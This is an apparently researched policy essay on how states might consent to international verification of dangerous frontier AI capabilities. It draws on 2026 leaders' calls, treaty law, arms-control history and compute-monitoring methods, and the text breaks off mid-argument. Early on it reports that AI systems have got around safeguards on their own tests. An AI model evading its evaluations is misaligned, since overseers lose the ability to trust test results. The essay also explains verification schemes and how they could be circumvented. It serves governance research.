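# Winning states' consent to international verification of dangerous AI capabilities: what to build, what to agree and who joins first

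## What states are being asked to accept

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models is a joint statement, about a page long, by national leaders on the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched it on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Towards the end, it raises the idea of an international institution that could, among other things, help with verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its obligations. That evidence would concern dangerous capabilities, which are abilities of an AI system that could lead to mass harm or loss of human control, such as giving substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or carrying out cyberattacks autonomously.

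### The Call and its signatories

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders give recent developments as their reasons. AI systems have got around the safeguards on their own tests and broken into real computer systems, and scientists and company heads have warned that AI development may outpace anyone's ability to manage it.

The leaders make three requests. They want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that require testing before a model goes into use and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution that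 could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous capability that triggers a duty or a meeting of states.

The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, because a company can promise to test its models but only a government can require it to by law. UN members are asked only to "explore" an institution, not to found one.

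Twenty-two leaders signed the text at launch, representing 20 states and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The states included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries. The addition was probably Austria, which had joined by then according to Kosmo's *KI außer Kontrolle?*. By 20 November the total had reached 32 states and the Commission, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, whose briefing Global Issues covered in *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

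The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea were missing from the launch list. The absence of the United States and China matters most because they are the leading states in this field. Their companies and agencies can build frontier AI, and a verification regime would chiefly restrict their conduct. Most of the signatories are middle powers, with diplomatic, financial or supply-chain weight but few frontier models of their own to restrain.

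Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported on 23 September that France had not signed the Norway–Finland call, but added that this did not necessarily mean France opposed it. Seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron issued his own call, which cites the Norway–Finland text among the efforts it builds on. Press accounts that say France supports "the call" may therefore mean either document. Gill gave a total of 32 without names, so it remains unclear from that figure whether France has since joined the Norway–Finland call.

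Almost everything about the institution is still undecided. The leaders do not specify its legal form. Either a treaty or a General Assembly resolution could create it; a resolution created the UN's scientific panel on AI in 2025. A resolution needs no ratification, but it cannot impose duties of this kind on states. The leaders also do not say what to measure, what level would count as a threshold, or who would declare that a model has crossed it. Their only wording on inspection rights is "enable verification", which could cover anything from publishing test methods to sending inspectors into data centres. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) observed that governments would still have to negotiate all of this.

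### Paris and Bridgetown

Macron held his meeting on 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) puts attendance at about fifty, some by video: the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, the US Treasury secretary, UN and OECD officials, executives of seven companies, and researchers including Yoshua Bengio. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to the French, the call was new because AI companies made commitments in the same document as governments. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

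The signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The other details here come from ABC Color, which gives the fullest account. Evaluators would look especially at cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, and the signatories would publish the non-sensitive results in one public repository. The signatories also promise better early warning of serious incidents and will study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and agree to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Developers agree to disclose their models' known capabilities, limits and risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, build in ways to interrupt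 them, and strengthen internal oversight.

This is much more specific than the Norway–Finland text about what developers should do, but no firmer. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the Élysée's communiqué sets no timetable and no sanctions, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which suggests that at least one participant thinks it has kept considerable discretion. Counts of the signatories vary slightly. Gill gave 17 states and 10 developers on 20 November. Three days later Macron gave 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, in a video message that also proposed tying market access to the call's principles. The call is open to new signatories, so both counts may have been right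 when given. The US Treasury secretary only attended the meeting.

Macron's message went to Bridgetown, where António Guterres, in his last weeks as UN secretary-general, and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. Guterres had welcomed the Norway–Finland Call on the day it launched, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He now asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists its proposed elements as common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models,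 and help for countries that cannot manage these things alone. Low-income countries need that help, since they have six incident response teams while high-income countries have 500, according to Gill, who cited the World Development Report.

Before the summit opened, Gill had already lowered any expectation that "oversight" would mean inspection, saying "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". He described something countries could use to build their own arrangements. The organisers also kept military uses of AI off the agenda, which is a large exclusion because the same model can serve a bank and an army. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the hosts' closing statement as a political appeal without firm funding. The article found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, although the UN had expected a senior American diplomat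 and Chinese experts to take part.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December. He intends to advise his successor to pay particular attention to the control of AI, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. An outgoing secretary-general can do little more than that. The next UN meetings are an informal plenary of the General Assembly on 15 December and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an open forum for all member states, in May 2027. Britain wants AI near the top of the agenda during its G20 presidency that year. The United States and China have opened their own dialogue.

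### How a treaty comes to bind a state

These texts are political statements, so the leaders' signatures do not make them legally binding. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980, contains the rules that distinguish such statements from legal commitments.

Under Article 2 of the Convention, a treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between foreign ministers amounted to a binding agreement between Qatar and Bahrain, because the minutes recorded commitments the two governments had accepted. The Norway–Finland text contains no such commitments and only lists things that leaders would like companies and governments to do. The Paris text does use the language of commitment, but companies also signed it, and the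 French presidency presents it as a declaration.

If governments wrote a treaty on frontier AI, each state's representative would first sign the agreed text. For most important treaties, signing is not yet consent to be bound, the act by which a state accepts the obligations in law. A state that has signed has only a limited duty, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Consent normally comes with ratification, which a government declares to the other parties once it has the domestic approval its constitution requires. In the United States, that approval takes two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators could block an AI treaty the president had signed. Presidents can also conclude executive agreements, which need no such vote. A state that did not sign while the treaty was open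 for signature can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

Decades can pass between signature and ratification. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The US Senate rejected it 51 to 48 in 1999, and China has not ratified it. The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but never ratified it, while China acceded in 1997. American government lawyers still treat much of the convention as customary law, which grows out of states' general practice and binds them without a treaty.

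A treaty usually takes effect only after more than one state has ratified it. Negotiators write in an entry-into-force condition, which sets how many states, or which ones, must ratify before the treaty binds any of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, from any states, and entered into force in 1997. The test-ban treaty needs ratification by 44 named states and, thirty years on, has still not entered into force.

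Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty but never ratified it. In 2014, arbitrators in The Hague still ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, because they found that Russia had been applying the treaty provisionally when it broke up the company.

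States can also limit what they accept. A state may ratify a treaty with a reservation, which excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state, if the treaty doesn't forbid it and the reservation is compatible with the treaty's purpose. Most arms-control treaties also allow states to withdraw.

All these rules rest on Article 34, under which a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. If all 32 states behind the Norway–Finland Call ratified a strict AI treaty tomorrow, it would not bind the United States or China. An outside state can take on an obligation under the treaty only by expressly accepting it in writing (Article 35). Members cannot obtain that acceptance by force, since Article 52 voids any treaty procured by an unlawful threat or use of force. Article 52 does not mention economic pressure.

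The UN Security Council offers one apparent way round the rule. Every UN member has agreed, in the UN Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions, and the Council has occasionally used this power to impose general duties. In 2004 it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of non-state groups, without asking them to ratify a treaty. The Council could in principle bind nearly every state to a rule on frontier AI, but it could not bind the United States or China against their will, because each has a veto.

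Finally, a treaty applies to companies only through their governments. The United States or China would have to pass and enforce a national law to bind OpenAI or DeepSeek to an international rule. The promises developers made in Paris don't commit their governments, so although a company can open its models to outside evaluators, its government can later forbid it.

### Four acts of consent

"Joining" a verification regime can refer to at least four separate acts by a state. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reports that Støre has compared the institution he has in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the four acts are easy to distinguish in the nuclear record.

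A state that joins an organisation ratifies its founding statute, pays its dues and gets a vote. India, Israel and Pakistan all belong to the IAEA, but none has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons.

When a state accepts an obligation, it makes a promise about its own conduct. This does not require an organisation. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, forbids its parties to develop or stockpile biological weapons but has no inspectorate.

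States are also being asked to admit inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises to accept safeguards, the inspections, accounts and seals the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. The United States and China have nevertheless opened some of their civilian plants to the agency under voluntary agreements. They admit inspectors without having promised not to build nuclear weapons, which is the promise inspectors check elsewhere.

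The last act is agreeing that someone else may judge the state's conduct and that the judgement will have consequences. Iran was a member of the IAEA, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and subject to inspections when the agency's board found in 2005 that it had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement. The next year the Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium until further notice. The UN Charter obliged Iran to comply, but it went on enriching. Even where the consequence is only a court case, the International Court of Justice cannot hear it unless the state has accepted the court's jurisdiction as well as the rule, in the same treaty or elsewhere.

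Calder, a hypothetical state, is home to two frontier AI companies and several very large data centres. When an International AI Agency opens for membership, Calder ratifies its statute within a month. It pays a sixth of the agency's budget, lends its best evaluators to the standards committee and wins a seat on the board. Newspapers report that Calder has joined the regime.

The members then draw up a protocol under which no party will allow the release of a model that gives substantial help in making a biological weapon until the agency's tests show that the model's safeguards work. Calder signs the protocol but does not ratify it. Its ministers sincerely explain that national law already covers the problem. Signing creates a limited duty, but otherwise Calder owes the agency only its dues and ordinary cooperation, and has no obligations concerning its models.

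A year later the agency asks to examine the training records of an unreleased Calderian model and to test it on the company's premises. The statute requires the consent of the state concerned, and Calder refuses, citing trade secrets and the work its armed forces run on the same machines. It sends a written summary instead. Some months later, a majority of the board concludes from leaked documents that the model has crossed the threshold, and the board adopts a finding to that effect. Calder votes against it and points out, correctly, that findings are advisory under the statute. The company releases the model.

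Calder has broken no rules. It remains a member in good standing, and it has helped write the tests that the protocol's parties must apply to their own companies. A careful government could honestly give every one of those reasons. Calder's membership also gave the agency money, the knowledge of Calder's evaluators, and a telephone line that works in an emergency. People disagree about whether these benefits are a foundation for the other three acts or a comfortable substitute for them, and Calder's case alone cannot settle the dispute.

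A state need not take the acts in that sequence. Calder might have let evaluators in while refusing any promise about releases, much as the nuclear powers did with their civilian plants. Or it might have accepted the protocol and rejected inspection. Calder may not even have the authority to permit inspection, because access to a data centre needs the consent of the state where it stands, which may not be the state where the company has its headquarters. For example, the United Arab Emirates, which signed the Norway–Finland Call at launch, has been building very large data centres with American firms.

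Measured against the four, the texts of autumn 2026 ask states for very little. Støre and Stubb invite governments to consider creating something they might later join. "Enable verification" could develop into a right of inspection, but it could also lead to nothing. Convening states when a model crosses a threshold is a consequence of sorts, but a meeting is the mildest one available. The developers in Paris have made the clearest offer of access so far, but they could make it only on their own behalf.

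Each act also demands far more of some states than of others. Barbados has no frontier developer, so a duty to restrain one would require almost nothing of it, and inspectors would have little to inspect there. At Bridgetown, Mottley wanted a power for buyers, a "kill switch" with which her government could cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency. A limit on releases, an inspector in the data centre and a board with the power to declare a breach would each intrude on the most valuable companies of the United States and China and, quite possibly, on their military programmes. A campaign that begins with willing states will collect many signatures from states with little to verify, but it may collect none for years if it begins with the two leading states. Negotiators therefore have to decide in what order to seek the four acts, and from which states.

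## How dangerous AI capabilities differ from the usual subjects of treaties

What a government gives up by admitting inspectors depends on what they are looking for. Arms-control treaties have mostly dealt with objects that inspectors can count, such as missiles, warships and shells filled with nerve agent. Dangerous AI capabilities differ from these in six ways, and each changes what a state would be consenting to. Earlier negotiators faced something like each of these differences, but it is hard to think of a treaty that involved all six.

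### Capabilities show up in tests

Missiles are physical objects, and two competent inspectors will arrive at the same count. But to learn whether an AI model can help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, evaluators have to set it tasks and judge its answers, often after the developer has finished training it. The result depends on which tasks they choose, which tools they give the model and how hard they try.

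A state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one is much harder, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). When a model fails a test, it may be incapable of the task or the testers may have prompted it poorly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the science of evaluation as still at an early stage and warns that evaluators may be unable to assess many important properties of AI systems, even if engineers solve the security problems of testing a rival's model.

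A state that accepts a limit of 1,000 warheads knows what it is agreeing to, but one that accepts a capability threshold must also accept a test, the people who run it and someone's interpretation of the results. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that some past inspection procedures required no such interpretation, because inspectors only had to establish whether a substance was present.

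Like an AI capability, the yield of a nuclear explosion has to be inferred from measurements. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. At first each government had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves, which travel differently through different rock. Seismology was a far more settled science than AI evaluation is now, but the estimates were still disputed. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the American method was overestimating Soviet yields. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, 16 years after the two countries agreed on the limit, once they had measured explosions together at each other's test sites and negotiated a new verification protocol they both accepted.

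### One cluster, many kinds of work

Governments could avoid some of this by monitoring computation instead. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, so negotiators could set a compute threshold, a number of operations used as a measurable proxy for capability. Data centres are hard to hide because they are large and draw a great deal of power.

The same computing cluster can train a prohibited model one day and a medical one the next, or sort satellite pictures for an intelligence service. Harack and colleagues note that satellite images show roughly how big a data centre is but not what its chips are calculating. Spies may learn more, but not reliably enough to support a treaty. A state that wants to check another's computing will therefore need that state's cooperation.

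The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe classify technologies by how easily their military uses can be distinguished from their civilian ones, and by how far they are integrated into the armed forces and the wider economy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this classification to AI. Inspectors need to see more when the uses are hard to distinguish, and they see more that is unrelated to the inspection when the technology is widely used.

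By the early 1970s, long-range missiles in silos had become easy to tell from space rockets and had only one use, so the superpowers could limit them without inspections. Military uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell from civilian ones, but the technology is mostly separate from others, which helps to explain why states tolerate intrusive safeguards. Drones and cyber weapons are hard to tell from civilian technology and widely used, and attempts to limit technologies of that kind have nearly always failed. Daley puts frontier computing somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, where a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A big computing cluster is easier to find than a fermenter, but it may have more uses.

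Governments faced the same problem with aircraft between the world wars. Factories that built airliners could soon switch to building bombers, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes British officials worrying about "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation". The great powers discussed limits on air forces but never agreed on any. Battleships, by contrast, took years to build, usually in the open, where newspapers and spies could count them. The great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties without any inspections.

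### When inspection endangers the inspected

Inspectors could have checked the aircraft factories, as Allied inspectors did in defeated Germany. Britain opposed the idea partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If inspectors revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

Coe and Vaynman build a general theory on cases like this. Arms races are expensive, and both sides would be better off agreeing to stop. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could always remove that fear by giving inspectors enough access. They argue that states refuse to give this access because it can hurt them.

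In one model of arms control, one state monitors another that might arm. The monitoring state needs enough access to deter secret cheating, but that access also exposes weaknesses, such as a poorly defended base or a shortage of spare parts. Beyond some point, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. The other state can foresee this and will refuse to allow that much access. A deal is possible only if the access needed to deter cheating is no more than the monitored state will allow.

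Some invented numbers show how better technology can raise the minimum chance of detection needed to deter cheating. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 10 to a state, compared with being caught and punished, and secretly acquiring the weapon is worth 40. An attempt takes resources worth 1 and has a 10% chance of success in a given period, so its expected gain is 3 before counting the possible loss of the agreement. The state loses that 10 if the attempt succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if inspectors notice a failed attempt. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once inspectors have about a 22% chance of noticing a failed attempt. If better technology doubles the chance of success to 20%, inspectors need about a 63% chance. If the most access a state can safely allow gives inspectors a 50% chance, it could sign the agreement in the first case but not the second.

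Coe and Vaynman assume that inspectors can get as close to certainty as they like if the state gives them enough access. This is reasonable for missiles but doubtful for AI capabilities, because evaluators with complete access to a model may still not discover everything it can do. So an agreement that limited AI capabilities directly could fail even between two states with nothing else to hide.

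Outsiders can badly misread a state's refusal to admit inspectors, as they did in Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing UN inspectors. They had good reason to want to enter his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

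If a government keeps inspectors out of a data centre, other states would struggle to tell whether it is training a forbidden model or protecting military work on the same machines.

The design of inspections can also ease the trade-off. Early in the 1980s American negotiators proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that they could not accept the same at home. For the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 they settled for continuous monitoring of one production plant. They also devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet plant at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

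The sensor was only part of the reason Soviet leaders accepted inspections. They had also decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, which made inspections embarrassing but not dangerous. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic uncertainty, including changes of leader and social unrest, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. If she is right, when one government rejects an offer of AI inspections, it may be worth repeating the offer to its successor.

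### Secrets that belong to companies

Companies own most frontier models, and they guard both their training methods and the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights has the product. A state that admits inspectors therefore puts its companies' secrets at risk as well as its own. Those companies will have views on the treaty, and in the United States they will lobby the senators who vote on it.

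The Chemical Weapons Convention is the encouraging precedent. Under it, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit private chemical plants, and the main American industry association supported the treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would model an AI inspectorate on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry.

Biological weapons are the discouraging precedent. States spent years negotiating an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention and gave up in 2001. To distinguish offensive from defensive work, inspectors would have had to gather information about the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including its trade secrets. Daley adds that the negotiators disagreed over biodefence and export controls, so commercial secrecy was not the only cause of the failure.

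AI looks more like biology than chemistry in how hard it is to inspect without exposing secrets. A chemical inspector can often test for a listed substance while the plant keeps the rest of its process hidden. In AI, inspectors most need to examine the model, which is also what its owner most wants to hide.

Inspectors could take companies' secrets to rivals. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the OPCW and the IAEA earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The OPCW also limits its inspectors' service to seven years. Under similar terms, an inspector of AI companies would leave knowing several companies' methods well, and would very likely be offered a job by one of their rivals. A government may find it hard to persuade its companies that a confidentiality agreement is enough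 protection.

### What a state would have to disclose

Engineers are trying to reduce how much inspectors need to see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys the main methods, as do Scher and Thiergart. These methods differ a good deal in what they would reveal.

| What inspectors want to know | How they could find out | What the state would disclose |
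|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Inspectors count them and install cameras, or the chips report their own position | Exact sites if inspectors visit; perhaps only a general area if the chips report |
| Whether a declared training run is genuine | Inspectors rerun parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust | Code and training data, but only to the trusted data centre |
| Whether chips did other work as well | Devices record the traffic between chips, or sensors measure things such as power use | Detailed traffic, unless the devices analyse it confidentially; much less from power readings, which are also less precise |
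| What the model can do | Evaluators test it inside a protected part of the chip that conceals the weights | The test results |
| Whether a secret project exists | Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies | Whatever the staff know and are willing to tell |

Most of the technical methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart argue that states can often make up for immature technology with physical access, for example by sending people to count chips that cannot yet report their own location. This makes early verification possible, but it requires the inspected state to reveal more of its secrets. Waiting for better technology may let the state disclose less, but there would be no verification in the meantime.

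Harack and colleagues make the strongest case that verification could be ready soon. They assume unfavourable conditions, in which developers can spread training over many small data centres, algorithms may improve fast, armies and intelligence services will use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover even that work. They still conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but probably could within a few years of serious effort (their summary table assumes five). They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other sensitive mobile devices, where they expect verification to remain limited.

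The scheme uses cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix the content of a file without revealing it. While a data centre runs, inspected hardware would produce these codes for the programs, data and models in use. The state would later send the files to a neutral data centre that the parties had built and guarded together. The codes would show that nobody had swapped the files, and the neutral machines would report whether the work had followed the rules. If everything worked, inspectors would learn little else. Some recent chips can already produce the codes. For others, the parties could add separate devices to the network. These might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy, but the cost and difficulty of doing so at scale are still unknown.

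This is a much larger version of the INF sensor, and nobody has built it yet. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get round both the chip-based methods and the added devices until research has advanced substantially. They also point out that a model might be dangerous even if inspectors established beyond doubt that it used fewer than a certain number of operations. The Oxford finding, if it holds up, would do much to address the problems of shared clusters and company secrets, but it would not make evaluations better at finding capabilities.

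Daley is less sure that better technology will bring states closer to agreement. He considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. A series of even routine compliance records might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing would be in a crisis. The other side could also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI.

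A government that worries about this will hand over less data, which leaves the other side less certain of its compliance. Better analysis can recover some of that certainty, but it also makes it harder to predict what else the data will reveal. The inspected government then assumes the worst about each new request, just as the monitoring government wants to make more of them. Domestic opponents of the treaty can cite any remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard, which requires still more access, so better monitoring can make agreement harder.

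Daley has no AI treaty on which to test this argument, and some of the Cold War evidence counts against it. Better satellites made the first strategic arms limits possible, and a better sensor helped to produce the INF Treaty. Harack and colleagues add that an inspection does the inspected state no harm if intelligence agencies already know everything it would reveal. Daley does not consider this. The effect of better technology seems to depend on the kind of improvement. A sensor used to check one fact about one missile makes inspection safer, while software that lets inspectors draw conclusions from all the available data makes it more dangerous. AI verification would probably involve both.

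Daley wants monitoring systems to separate information about whether a state is complying from everything else, and to let the inspected state check what the systems collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether such a system would withstand a hostile government. A state's consent would therefore need to cover what happens to the data afterwards as well as who may enter the building.

### A limit that drifts

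Even a perfectly verified compute threshold gets weaker over time, because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose a treaty sets its threshold at C operations and training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years, a developer needs only C/g^t operations to train a model as capable as one that required C operations at the start.

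A threshold could lose most of its value before it took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention took about 4.25 years to enter into force after opening for signature in January 1993. Over that time, the computation required would fall by a factor of about 107 if it fell threefold each year (g = 3), and by a factor of about 2,000 if it fell sixfold (g = 6).

A developer would need about 29,000 chips running for 100 days to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations, if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model fell by a factor of 3 each year, about 270 of these chips could do it in the same time 4.25 years later. If it fell by a factor of 6 each year, 14 chips would be enough. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips over several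 months, and most of those methods could easily miss a project that small.

The true rate is uncertain. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Their range of five to 14 months puts g between about 1.8 and 5.3, so a g of 6 is a deliberately fast case. At the slow end, the computation needed would fall only by a factor of about 12 in 4.25 years. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, and the ability to plan a cyberattack may improve faster or slower than that. Daley mentions another weakness in the threshold, which is that reasoning models can gain new abilities without a new training run by computing for longer when they answer.

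Naval designers once got around a tonnage limit in a similar way. The Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany to build new armoured ships of no more than 10,000 tons. The designers of the *Deutschland*, launched in 1931, saved enough weight with a welded hull and diesel engines to give it 11-inch guns, far larger than those on other navies' cruisers of similar size. They also cheated a little on the tonnage, but most of the gain came from engineering.

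States would therefore have to consent to both the threshold and a procedure for revising it. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can change its lists of chemicals without each ratifying the change. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the parties agreed in November 2019 to list that family of agents. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack, which is quick by diplomatic standards. Over the same period, a compute threshold would weaken by a factor of about 12 if g were 3, and about 56 if g were 6.

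The convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, so the delay left a gap only in declarations and inspections. An AI treaty whose only rule was a compute threshold would have no general ban to cover what the threshold missed.

A procedure for revising a threshold is probably harder to ratify than a fixed threshold. Legislators would be approving limits not yet written, and a leading state may insist on a veto over every change. With a veto, it could keep the old threshold in place while its companies' algorithms improved.

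### After the model has been copied

Nuclear inspectors can detect a diversion a little late and still leave governments time to protest, impose sanctions or threaten force. The IAEA bases its detection targets on roughly how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. It aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within about a year.

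A finished model leaves much less time to respond. Its developer can copy the weights and send them to another country within hours, and Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that nobody has copied a set of data. If inspectors discover a prohibited training run after the weights have been copied, they provide what Daley calls "information, not a warning". The Norway–Finland Call proposes that states convene when a capability threshold is crossed, but by then the model may already be in several places.

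The closest nuclear parallel to a copied AI model is a weapon design. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, it surrendered drawings it had bought from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The IAEA could account for Libya's centrifuges but not for every copy of the drawings. Investigators later found electronic weapon designs on computers belonging to Swiss members of the network. But a drawing is of little use without uranium or plutonium, which remain under safeguards. A copied model needs chips to run, but far fewer than it took to train, so controlling chips once a model has been copied gives weaker protection than safeguards on nuclear material.

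States would thus have to consent to monitoring while a model is still in training, before anyone has broken a rule. Daley thinks they would also need rapid procedures for challenging a suspicious run and penalties agreed in advance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would go further and have unusual computing patterns trigger an inspection automatically, because governments tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator is backed by a great power. With an automatic trigger, no government would have to make an accusation, but a leading state would also lose the chance to talk others out of making one.

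Scher and Thiergart suggest another way to gain time: securing a model's weights so well that they cannot leave the data centre, and then monitoring that data centre closely. Companies already have good reasons to want the security. But the monitoring would put inspectors or their devices beside a company's most valuable file for as long as it is in use.

### A lead that might last

When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their strategic missiles in 1972, they had roughly equal forces and each could destroy the other, so neither gave up a winning position by signing. Daley doubts that AI offers the same basis for restraint, because the state that gets ahead might use its models to build better ones and stay ahead permanently.

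The current situation with AI resembles the early nuclear years more than the 1970s. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority to control the dangerous parts of nuclear energy, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and did not want to stay permanently behind under a system its rival had designed. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

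Harack and colleagues mention a pessimistic reading of history in which states have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. The great powers could renounce biological weapons in 1972 partly because they had nuclear ones. It is not obvious what a state could use instead if it gave up frontier AI.

Coe and Vaynman reach a more hopeful result. In their model, states can reach an agreement even if cheating would bring a decisive advantage, as long as inspectors can see everything without harming the state they inspect. Each side would then know at once if the other started arming, and both would save the cost of an arms race. But inspectors of AI probably cannot see everything, as discussed under the first difference. Coe and Vaynman also treat arming purely as an expense, whereas frontier AI models earn their owners billions of dollars. A leading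 state that held them back would therefore lose income as well as a possible military edge.

Daley sees little reason for a leading state to accept monitoring if it is confident of a decisive and lasting lead in AI. If neither the United States nor China is confident of such a lead, both may value a warning of what the other is doing. He therefore considers a duty to declare large training runs and have them monitored, without any cap on capability. Both countries could then continue to develop AI as fast as they liked, but they would lose the chance to surprise each other. That loss would matter most to a state that was counting on surprise to win.

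## The case for founding the institution before states accept limits

Some people think now is the right time to found an inspection agency, even though neither leading state has agreed to any limit on dangerous AI capabilities and engineers have yet to build most of the tools that could verify one. They argue that agencies take a long time to build and that governments may need this one at short notice.

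### The argument and two versions of it

In premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. States need longer to build a body they trust than engineers need to develop a method of verification.
2. States accept inspection more readily from a body they already know.
3. A crisis may open a short period in which governments would agree to limits they now refuse.
4. So the body should already exist when that period begins.

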